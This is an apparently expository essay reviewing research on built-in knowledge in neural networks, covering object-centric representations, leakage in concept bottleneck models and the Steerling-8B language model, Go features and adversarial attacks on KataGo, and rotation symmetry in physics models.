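Game scores depend on perception, exploration and control, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the representation. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, removed exploration and control by testing networks on questions about still images, such as how many objects of a certain kind a picture contains. A network might see red cubes and blue spheres in training and then have to answer questions about blue cubes.

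The researchers generated three sets of images and kept 20 per cent of the possible combinations of properties, such as shape, size and material, for the test. For each set, they made three training sets of equal size, with progressively fewer of the other combinations. One kind of network received 256 vectors from DINOv2, a pretrained image model, each describing a patch of the picture. The other received seven slots computed from the same vectors. The table shows how many percentage points the slots added to accuracy on the unseen combinations.

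| Image set | Question-answering network | Most combinations in training | Fewer | Fewest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | Small (2 layers) | +7.0 | +12.3 | +5.6 |
| | Large (5 layers) | −2.9 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Super-CLEVR | Small | −0.3 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| | Large | −3.5 | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| MOVi-C | Small | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| | Large | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Slots helped the small network in eight of nine cases. With the large network, patches did better than slots when training was varied and about as well when it was not. On CLEVRTex with the most combinations, switching patches from the small network to the large one raised accuracy from 69.5 to 85.4 per cent, a bigger gain than slots gave. With the fewest combinations, the larger network and slots each added about 5.5 points.

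The number of images mattered in a similar way. On MOVi-C with the most combinations, the small network did better with slots than with patches at every sample size from 1,024 to 40,000 images. With the large network, patches overtook slots only at 40,000. Kapl and colleagues conclude that object representations generalise better when data, variety or computing power is limited, and that patches can match or beat them when all three are plentiful.

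Another network was trained on the true properties of every object, the equivalent of reading positions from a game's memory. On CLEVRTex, it answered almost every question about unseen combinations correctly after training on the most combinations, but struggled to reach 80 per cent after training on the fewest. Perfect object descriptions did not make up for too little variety in training. The Pong agent also had perfect positions, but it rarely saw the ball and the opponent at different heights.

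On the most varied Super-CLEVR training set, patches needed 1.5 times as much computation as slots to reach the same accuracy, and three times as much to get 3.5 points ahead. These figures cover only the network that answers the questions. They exclude the computation used to train the slot encoder, which the researchers trained separately for every training set, so the saving is greatest when one encoder can serve many tasks.

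## Named concepts inside classifiers and language models

The numbers in the Pong agent's object list came from the game's memory, so the number for the ball's height contained only that height. In a concept bottleneck, a neural network has to estimate the named quantities itself. Because training determines what each number contains, a number that people have labelled "red wings" may also carry information about the bird's beak, or about the species that the model is supposed to predict.

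### Three ways to train the two stages

In a concept bottleneck, h maps the input to concepts and q maps the concepts to an answer. Training both stages requires examples with an input x, human labels c for the concepts and a correct answer y. In 2020, Koh and colleagues described three ways to train them. L_c is the error on the concepts and L_y is the error on the answer.

- **Independent:** h minimises L_c(h(x), c), and q separately minimises L_y(q(c), y), using the human labels as its input.
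- **Sequential:** h trains first, in the same way. Then q trains on the outputs of the finished h, minimising L_y(q(h(x)), y).
- **Joint:** both stages train together, minimising λ · L_c(h(x), c) + L_y(q(h(x)), y).

The weight λ sets how strongly training pushes the middle layer to match its concept labels. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer still has labels, but training does not push it to match them.

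Independent training does not use h's concept estimates to train q, so q cannot learn to exploit their quirks. Sequential training does use those estimates, which lets q adapt to the quirks. Joint training also lets errors in the final answer change h's concept estimates.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect in a small artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if either concept is present. With joint training and λ = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the answer. With λ = 0.01, they followed the answer more closely than they followed the first concept. An independently trained model that passed on only 0 or 1 for each concept did not show this pattern.

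### How a score for "is a 3" can reveal odd or even

Suppose a model must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and its only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4". For a 7 or an 8, both labels are "no", so the model should do no better than chance. But if its score for "is a 3" is 0.04 for other odd digits and 0.01 for even ones, the second stage can tell them apart, although a person would read both scores as "no".

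Joint training rewards this leakage. With the usual logarithmic error, raising the score for an odd digit from 0.01 to 0.04 adds about 0.03 to the concept error, while replacing a 50/50 guess with a confident correct answer removes up to 0.69 from the answer error. The change therefore lowers the total error unless λ is large. Sequential training doesn't reward leakage, but it can still leak because a 9 tends to look more like a 4 than a 0 does.

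One measure of leakage is the conditional mutual information

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | c, ĉ)

where ĉ stands for the model's concept scores and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. The measure gives the amount that the scores reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true concept labels.

If all ten digits are equally common, the labels determine whether a digit is odd or even for 3 and 4. The other eight digits are half odd and half even, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, so H(y | c) = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the score for "is a 3" is relatively high for 80 per cent of those odd digits and 20 per cent of the even ones, knowing the score reduces the uncertainty about these digits from 1 bit to 0.72, so H(y | c, ĉ) = 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.58. The leakage is 0.22 bits, and it raises accuracy on the eight digits from 50 to 80 per cent. If the model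 rounded every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on, the leakage would be zero.

Concept scores can also leak information about other concepts, which makes repairs harder. Deleting the opponent from the Pong agent's input removed a shortcut, but after a concept is deleted from a leaky bottleneck, the remaining scores may still contain information about it.

Correcting a concept's score also becomes risky. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode evidence of spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly erase that evidence.

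### Keeping each unit to its concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but does not penalise any other information it contains. In the extreme case, a single unit could encode the whole image and still meet the objective perfectly.

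They tested this on five image datasets. For each dataset, they left some known properties out of the concept list, then trained two classifiers to predict those properties, one from the true concepts alone and one from the concepts plus the model's internal values. The difference in the classifiers' performance shows how much information the model retained beyond its concepts.

In Shapes3D, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, the task was to predict an object's shape from concepts such as its size and colour. These concepts predict shape poorly, yet an ordinary concept bottleneck model was right every time. Knowing the values of its units also removed 21 per cent of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which was not one of the concepts and was irrelevant to the task.

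The proposed remedy adds a penalty that pulls each unit towards a fixed value, 3 if its concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise to each unit, which hides small differences. A unit for "is a 3" would then stay near −3 for every other digit, odd or even. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strongest penalty tested. Leakage here is the share of uncertainty about omitted, task-relevant properties that the units remove.

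| Image set | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

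On the first two datasets, the penalty eliminated most of the accuracy, but the lost accuracy had never come from the concepts. Accuracy there also fell to 24 and 30 per cent with two existing methods that pass on only yes-or-no values. On photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by two to four percentage points and removed only part of the leakage, and on CIFAR-10 it removed hardly any. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the leakage is still difficult for varied images.

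The usual checks would not have revealed the leakage. On the bird photographs, the ordinary model predicted 96.3 per cent of concepts correctly and the strictest model 95.8 per cent, so high concept accuracy is not evidence against leakage. A low leakage figure can also be misleading. On Shapes3D, a weaker penalty cut leakage to 2.5 per cent, but the model still named every shape correctly. The leakage figure is based on wall and floor colours, and the model was evidently identifying the shape some other way.

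Almudévar and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with the true ones and measured the error in the final answer. In ordinary bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. Models with a weak or medium penalty generally responded best to these corrections. On AwA2, where little information leaked, all the methods responded about equally well.

### The case for keeping some leakage

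A model that must classify reptiles without a concept for scales will make mistakes if it uses only its listed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that people will not accept a much less accurate model for the sake of clean concepts. On this view, leakage is benign if the leaked information covers what the concept list misses and each concept keeps its own separate part of the representation, so that a correction changes only that concept.

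The main experiment used the same photographs of 200 bird species but kept only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model was trained independently, with no leakage. The other had 500 unlabelled units beside its 22 concept units, and its training included an extra term for the error in the answer when the true concept values replace all the estimates. Its second stage therefore learned to rely on the concept units for what they cover and on the unlabelled units for the rest.

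The leaky model identified 73.3 per cent of the birds correctly and the independent model 47.6 per cent, although their concept estimates were about equally good. Correcting concepts raised the leaky model's accuracy further but did not improve the same design without the extra term.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily for each species. With the extra term, the leaky model shared an average of 4.3 of these with the independent model, nearly as many as two independent models with different random starts shared (4.45). Without the term, it shared only 2.0. The term did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but it lengthened training by about 10 per cent in one design.

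The extra term can create concept units where none existed. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 units in an ordinary network and overwrote them with true concept values for part of the training, without training the network to predict the concepts. The units still came to track their concepts fairly well. The suggested reason is that storing a concept where its true value will appear is simpler than storing it elsewhere.

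These results show that leakage does not always make corrections useless. They are less convincing as evidence that a leaky model is as easy to check as one without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that any model with an incomplete concept list can give only partial explanations. That is true of explanations of why a bird belongs to its species, but not of why the model chose its answer. The independent model's answer depends only on 22 listed values, even when it is wrong. Nobody can trace an answer to listed values in this way when the model also uses 500 unlabelled units, and those units may contain a shortcut, such as the background of the photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

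For future work, Almudévar and colleagues propose adding a separate unit to hold useful information that the concepts miss. The 500 unlabelled units in the other paper serve much the same purpose.

### Steerling, a language model with a side channel

Guide Labs, an AI company, built such a side channel into a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the model, Steerling-8B. It works by filling in hidden tokens (words or pieces of words) in blocks of 64, instead of strictly from left to right. For each position it computes a vector h, which an ordinary language model would convert directly into a score for every possible token. Steerling first splits the vector into three parts:

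h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, sums the contributions of about 33,700 concepts that were named before training. The second, û, sums the contributions of roughly 100,000 concepts that the model formed during training, without labels. The last, ε, is the remainder. Only about a quarter of Steerling's concepts were therefore named in advance.

Each concept contributes a learned direction multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The final step is linear, so every token's score is the sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. For example, if "ambulance" has a score of 8, these might contribute 3, 4 and 1 respectively.

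This split is exact because ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original h. But the split is not a bottleneck, and the model could still write well even if every concept were meaningless. Training therefore has to push the information into the concepts.

The concept labels came from an automated process. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, software merged the tags into concepts, and a smaller model labelled about 11 billion passages. In a small study, people who saw only a concept's characteristic words rated how well its name fit them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

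The labels apply to whole passages, so training only requires a labelled concept to be active somewhere in the passage. If the concept's strength at position t is k_t, the model computes the probability that it appears at all as 1 − Π(1 − k_t). For example, two positions with a strength of 0.5 give 0.75. Further loss terms train the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss and penalise correlation between the two groups. Training also randomly drops parts of the remainder to keep the model from relying on it too heavily.

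To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues borrowed from independent training by at first giving the final step the true concept labels instead of the model's estimates. They reduced the use of true labels to half the time during the main training, which covered 1.2 trillion tokens, and to zero during a second phase of 150 billion tokens.

After the second phase, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 88 per cent of the total size of the contributions to token scores. In the "ambulance" example, this share would be (3 + 4)/8, or 88 per cent. It would be the same if the named concepts contributed nothing and the unnamed ones 7, so it does not measure how much of a prediction a person can read. Removing the remainder would have automatically raised the share to 100 per cent, but the researchers kept the remainder because a trial model without it was clearly less capable.

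They track four interpretability measures, none of which tests whether a named concept's strength carries information beyond its name. They do measure how strongly the named and unnamed parts overlap. The overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 when they trained the model to follow instructions, so the two parts became less well separated.

The next table compares average benchmark scores with those of ordinary models of similar size. The two columns use different sets of tests.

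| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scores about 6 points below the average of the other models, and the instruction-trained version about 12 points below. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation and different data, so these gaps do not measure how much the concepts alone reduce performance.

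A series of smaller models, trained with and without the concept layer, is a better test. Madsen and colleagues conclude from it that the concepts reduce performance slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale. The trend probably looks somewhat too favourable, because the concept layer makes up about 89 per cent of the smallest models and 4 per cent of Steerling-8B, and so handicaps the small ones most. The researchers point out this bias themselves, but they had no matching 8-billion-parameter model without concepts to settle the question.

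The concepts are also meant to work as controls. A user steers the model towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the hidden vectors in several layers before the split. After the main training, this often failed. Roughly a third of concepts, particularly less common ones, never became active however strongly the researchers steered. The main training had not included such additions, so the researchers trained the model to respond to them in four short extra phases.

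The researchers scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and for how well it read. The combined score rose from 1.02 after the main training to 1.15 after the second phase. Describing the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 before the second phase, so the built-in controls only about matched prompting.

### Changing concept values to correct medical errors

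In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tested whether people could use Steerling's concepts to correct its mistakes. They gave the model 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked it whether each contained a hazard that required action. Doctors had judged 144 of them hazardous. Steerling detected 51 of these, or 35 per cent, and raised false alarms in 78 of the 256 harmless cases.

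The researchers then tried to correct Steerling's errors in the 200 cases that a doctor had written for the study. Steerling had detected 47 hazards in these cases and missed 85. For each case, the researchers used the other cases to find the 20 concepts whose values differed most between detected and missed hazards. They overwrote those 20 values throughout the model's answer, trying five fixed levels from 0 to 1 as well as levels typical of detected hazards. As a control, they overwrote the values of 20 random concepts.

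| Change to 20 concepts | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Detected hazards lost (of 47) | Total detected (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47 |
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 | 39 |
| Hazard concepts set to a high level seen in detected cases | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 | 44 |

Every change in the table made the model detect fewer hazards, and the hazard concepts did no better than random ones. The best of the five fixed levels was 0, which switches the hazard concepts off. This result would be surprising if the concepts worked as hazard detectors.

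This may be because the selected concepts were almost equally strong in detected and missed cases, averaging 0.053 and 0.051, so there was almost no difference for a correction to restore. Of all concept values, 99.92 per cent were below 0.01.

Some of the changes in the model's answers may also have been noise, because the original answers involved random sampling and the researchers did not include a repeat run with the concepts unchanged. After the random change, the model detected 31 per cent of the hazards it had missed before and 38 per cent of those it had caught, so its new answers depended little on its old ones. The researchers also overwrote values at the split, whereas Madsen and colleagues steer by adding directions in earlier layers, so the study does not show that their method would fail on this task.

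Basu and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no concept layer. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal values ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98 per cent of the time, but the model's own answers identified only 45 per cent of the hazards. They interpret this as a gap between the information the model encodes and the answers it gives. Their most successful method for correcting the answers pushed Qwen's internal values strongly towards those of detected cases. It corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but caused the model to miss 4 of the 65 it had previously detected.

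The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers identified hazard warnings by searching the answers for keywords, and a better search raised Qwen's figure from 45 to 73 per cent. The classifier may also have used a shortcut. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only where a text came from would rank a hazardous case above a harmless one 83 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The trained classifier reached 96 per cent using only the first layer of the network, where it could have relied largely on wording.

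A readable concept can therefore be used to correct an error only if the model's answer depends on that concept and the concept's value differs between the model's successes and failures. The bird classifier learned to use its concept units because training repeatedly set them to their true values. In Steerling, the selected concepts had almost the same values when the model missed an emergency as when it detected one.

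## Go features and physical symmetries as computing power grows

Kapl and colleagues found that object descriptions helped image networks most when data, variety or computing power was limited. If that pattern is general, built-in knowledge loses its value as computers get faster. The best-known argument for this view is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

### The argument from scale

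Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers often build their own knowledge into their systems, and that this always helps at first. In the long run, progress stalls, and the knowledge can even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from general methods, mainly search and learning, that use far more computation.

Most research projects treat computing power as fixed, which makes human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But the price of computing keeps falling, so much more computing power becomes available over a slightly longer period. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

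Sutton accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says they tend to in practice, because researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, and because built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He concludes that researchers should build in only the ability to discover structure, and he lists objects and symmetries among the things to leave out. However, he notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Shifting the image therefore shifts the filter's output, so convolution is a built-in symmetry.

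A comparison at one scale cannot show whether built-in knowledge will still be useful as computing power grows. If the knowledge always saves the same fraction of the computation, cheaper hardware soon makes up for leaving it out. If the saving shrinks as systems grow, Sutton's case against building it in is stronger still. But if the saving grows, a system without the knowledge falls further behind with every increase in computing power.

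### Liberties and ladders

Go is one of Sutton's main examples. Two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group. A network can work out liberties from the stones' positions, but it first has to learn to trace each group. Alternatively, a few lines of code can count the liberties and pass the result to the network as an extra input.

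In a ladder, the attacker leaves a group with one liberty, the defender adds a stone to gain a second, and the attacker fills one of the two. This repeats in a zigzag across the board until the group reaches the edge and dies, unless it runs into a friendly stone on the way. The result can therefore depend on a single stone at the far side of the board. A program can follow the forced moves, whereas a convolutional network has to carry information about that stone across many small filters.

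Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, measured the effect of domain knowledge. They trained networks on professional games to predict the next move. They added five pieces of knowledge to the basic design, then removed these pieces one at a time.

| Version | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| All five additions | 36.77% |
| Without liberties | 35.65% |
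| Without reflection symmetry | 34.95% |
| Without any of the five | 33.45% |

The most valuable addition was the symmetry of the board. Mirroring a Go position also mirrors its best move. Clark and Storkey built this in by forcing each filter to be its own mirror image, so that a row of three weights had the form (a, b, a). Enforcing all the reflections cut the number of separate weights to about an eighth. They estimated that training on all eight mirrored and rotated versions of each position instead would have increased the training time for their largest network from four days to almost a month.

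The result from that largest network also supports Sutton. The network had all five additions, more layers and about four times the training time, and it predicted 41.06 per cent of moves. The extra scale added 4.3 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for all the built-in knowledge in the smaller network. Clark and Storkey did not repeat the removals on the larger network, so their results do not show whether the knowledge helped less there.

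### AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength without human games or hand-made features such as liberties. It learned by playing against itself. A network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations improved on them, and the network was then trained to imitate the search and predict the winner. This kind of training took enormous computing power; the main Go run of AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, used 41 years of processing time on Google's AI chips.

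KataGo, an open-source program from 2019, kept this method but brought back some of the old features. Its developer describes them in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020). The inputs mark groups with one, two or three liberties, stones that a ladder would capture, and "pass-alive" areas, which an algorithm can prove safe even if the opponent makes any number of moves in a row. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

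Most of that saving came from changes that were not specific to Go. In training runs of about two days, Wu removed one component at a time and estimated how much more training the program then needed to reach the same strength. Without the Go-specific inputs and two small rules about ending the game, it needed 1.55 times the training. At equal training, it was 161 rating points weaker, which corresponds to losing about 72 per cent of games against the full version. Removing any one of four techniques that would work in other games multiplied the training needed by between 1.25 and 1.60, for a combined factor of about 3.6.

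Wu also built Go knowledge into KataGo's training targets by having the network predict the final score and which player would end up owning each point. Removing these targets reduced training efficiency by a factor of 1.65. Wu's explanation is that the result of a game doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, while the ownership of each point does.

Wu concludes that AlphaZero succeeded without game-specific features but did not make them obsolete. Sutton could accept that and still regard the gain from such features as temporary. If the computing power available for a given price doubles every two years, it grows by the same factor of 1.55 in about 15 months. Wu measured the gain at only one length of training, so it could be smaller or larger in longer runs.

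Some of the strongest game programs still use hand-chosen inputs alongside large amounts of training data. Version 18 of the chess engine Stockfish introduced a "threat-input" network trained on more than 100 billion positions.

### Opponents that trick KataGo

Neither the features nor the self-play made KataGo reliable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents, called adversaries, solely to beat it. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

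The researchers' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few enemy stones still kept KataGo from scoring a large area. The researchers then used Go knowledge as a filter, much like a shield, by prohibiting KataGo from passing until all its legal moves lay inside its own pass-alive areas. The filtered version played about as well as before and won all 1,000 games against the adversary.

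The filter covers only passing, however. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the filtered KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the last move. This cyclic attack won 97 per cent of games when KataGo's search examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than it needs to be superhuman. The attack still won 72 per cent of games when the search examined ten million positions per move, although the adversary loses to human amateurs.

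The liberty inputs give little warning of this attack because they mark only groups with three liberties or fewer, and a large ring has more until the opponent has almost closed in. They probably did not cause the weakness either, because the same adversary, trained only against KataGo, also won a few per cent of its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two programs modelled on AlphaZero. More computation had not removed the weakness, as the network that lost had roughly 30 times as much training as the original KataGo.

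Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo-style defender searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-written cyclic positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more positions (May 2024 network) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
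| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| A transformer in place of convolution | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer had introduced the practice positions in December 2022. They stopped the original adversary completely, but a modified one soon won again. In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones to set up a recapture that a rule against repeating positions forbids. In the nine-round defence, each new version of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and nearly always beat the earlier ones too. KataGo still lost to new variants of the cyclic attack that a human could handle just as easily. The defence did increase the computation needed for an attack. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions won only 4 per cent at 4,096.

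Convolution works locally, so KataGo might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that could fail on large rings. The transformer was a test of this explanation because it can compare distant points directly, and it was vulnerable too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

A mixture of the two designs has since given better results on a narrower test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 games by the cyclic adversary, this cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. It also raised accuracy at recognising ladders from 59 to 80 per cent, without hand-crafted ladder inputs. But the games were recorded, so the adversary could not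 adapt to the new network, and earlier defences had also worked against attacks that could not adapt. KataGo has also moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger play, but this is not evidence that KataGo would resist a new adversary.

Building in Go knowledge has worked best against faults already identified. Ladders were once a common weakness of Go programs, but Wang notes that targeted countermeasures have fixed this in top programs such as KataGo. The filter on passing also worked against a known fault.

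### Rotating a molecule

Physics offers a different kind of knowledge. Suppose a network predicts the force on each atom in a molecule from the atoms' positions, and the force on one atom is (2, 0, 1). Rotating the whole molecule by 90 degrees about the vertical axis moves each point (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). Only the molecule's orientation has changed, so the force must rotate with it and become (0, 2, 1). The molecule's energy is a single number and must stay the same.

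A network f is equivariant if this holds for every input x and every rotation g:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

An engineer can guarantee this through the form of the network. A simple version computes the force on atom i as

fᵢ = Σ s(dᵢⱼ) · (xᵢ − xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other atoms j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between atoms i and j, and s is a function that the network learns. Rotating the molecule leaves every distance unchanged and rotates every difference xᵢ − xⱼ, so the sum rotates too. This is true whatever s the network learns, even before training. Shifting the molecule changes nothing, as with the relative positions in the Atari games.

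The alternative is data augmentation, in which the engineer leaves the network unrestricted and trains it on rotated copies of the examples, with the forces rotated to match. A Go program can train on all eight rotations and reflections of a position, but a molecule has infinitely many orientations, so its network learns the symmetry only approximately and may be more accurate in some orientations than in others.

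### A constant advantage for colliding objects

By 2024 some prominent models had dropped built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, uses an unrestricted network trained with data augmentation. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested whether that choice becomes better as data and computation grow.

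In the task, between three and ten rigid objects fall and collide in a simulator. A network receives the objects' shapes and their positions at two moments, and predicts their positions at the next. The researchers compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one of similar design. Even the standard transformer had some built-in knowledge, because both networks moved each object as a rigid whole, which had substantially improved results in early trials.

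One set of experiments held computation fixed and varied the number of distinct training examples. With few examples, the equivariant network did much better than the standard one without augmentation. Augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the examples thousands of times. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still did better.

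In the other set, data were practically unlimited and computation varied from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The researchers fitted a power law to each network's lowest achievable error L for a training budget of C operations:

L_standard = 1.03 / C^0.268 and L_equivariant = 0.14 / C^0.236

The exponent determines how quickly error falls as computation grows. At every level of computation tested, the equivariant network's error was about half the standard network's. On the fitted curve, the standard network would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error, so equivariance reduced the computation needed by much more than KataGo's features did.

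The two exponents are too close to tell apart statistically. If the estimates were exact, the advantage would shrink slowly and disappear near 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested, but the data are equally compatible with an advantage that never shrinks.

Counting operations may also overstate the equivariant network's advantage. Brehmer and colleagues found that training times could differ tenfold between models with the same operation count, and their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. Until someone writes faster code, a 13-fold saving in operations could bring a much smaller saving in training time.

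### A growing advantage for forces between atoms

A year later, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) reached a different answer to the same question in chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, they trained networks on 34 million examples to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. Calculating these from quantum mechanics is slow, so a fast and accurate network would let chemists simulate far more molecules.

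All four networks used message passing, which repeatedly updates each atom's description with information from nearby atoms, but they represented geometry differently. The last column below is calculated from the exponent γ. Error falls as C to the power −γ, so halving the error takes 2^(1/γ) times the computation.

| Network | Geometric knowledge | Exponent γ | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
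|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotation symmetry built in | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed directional patterns | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore widens the gap between eSEN and the unconstrained network by a factor of 1.8. The equivariant networks also improved faster with more data and more parameters. To address the objection about inefficient code, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also fitted the curves to hours of actual training time, and the more geometrically structured networks again improved faster.

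Training on rotated copies did not substitute for the built-in structure. When the researchers added a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule, each training step took six times as much computation and the exponent for computation did not improve. When they trained on 1 per cent of the data, repeated 100 times, the unconstrained network overfitted without augmentation. With augmentation, its exponent returned to the usual value of about 0.14, but the network still fell further behind eSEN as computation grew.

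Most of the improvement in the table, though, seems to come from how much geometric detail a network can represent while respecting the symmetry, rather than from symmetry alone. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all build in rotation symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. That range is much larger than the increase from no symmetry to EGNN. Allowing more detailed directional patterns in eSEN also raised its exponent while the rest of the design stayed the same.

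The study also leaves out ordinary transformers, which were unstable on this task in the researchers' trials. Brehmer and colleagues had used transformers for both of their networks, which may partly explain why they found similar exponents. Both studies were small compared with commercial training runs, and each network in the chemistry study had to fit on a single graphics processor.

### Exact laws and useful heuristics

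A liberty count is always correct but only loosely related to winning. Groups with few liberties are often in danger, but a group with many can still be lost, as KataGo's ring-shaped groups were. The stones' positions determine the count, so a network with enough training can learn to compute it. Providing the count as a feature therefore mainly reduces the training needed, and this advantage can disappear as computing power grows.

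Rotation symmetry holds exactly for every isolated molecule, so more data will never contradict it. An equivariant network cannot make predictions that violate the symmetry, so none of its training goes to correcting them. An unconstrained network has to keep reducing its violations as its other errors shrink. This plausibly explains why the equivariant network's advantage lasts, but not why it grows. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had no reason to expect such a large effect, because a molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates and rotations account for only three of them. They call for a theory to explain the effect. With colliding objects, an equally exact symmetry gave an advantage that stayed roughly constant.

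The evidence therefore counts against Sutton's advice not to build in symmetries, at least for physical problems at the scales tested. It does not count against his broader warning about heuristics, since nobody has measured how the value of Go features changes with scale. The 2014 Go results fit this distinction between symmetries and heuristics, because the exact symmetry of the board helped more than the liberty count.

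Researchers sometimes leave an exact physical law out of a network to save computation. The forces on atoms follow from how the energy changes as the atoms move. A network that computes forces this way is guaranteed to conserve energy in a simulation, but it is slower to train. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh use networks that predict forces directly, and note that engineers can restore the link to energy in a final stage of training, after most of the computation is done.

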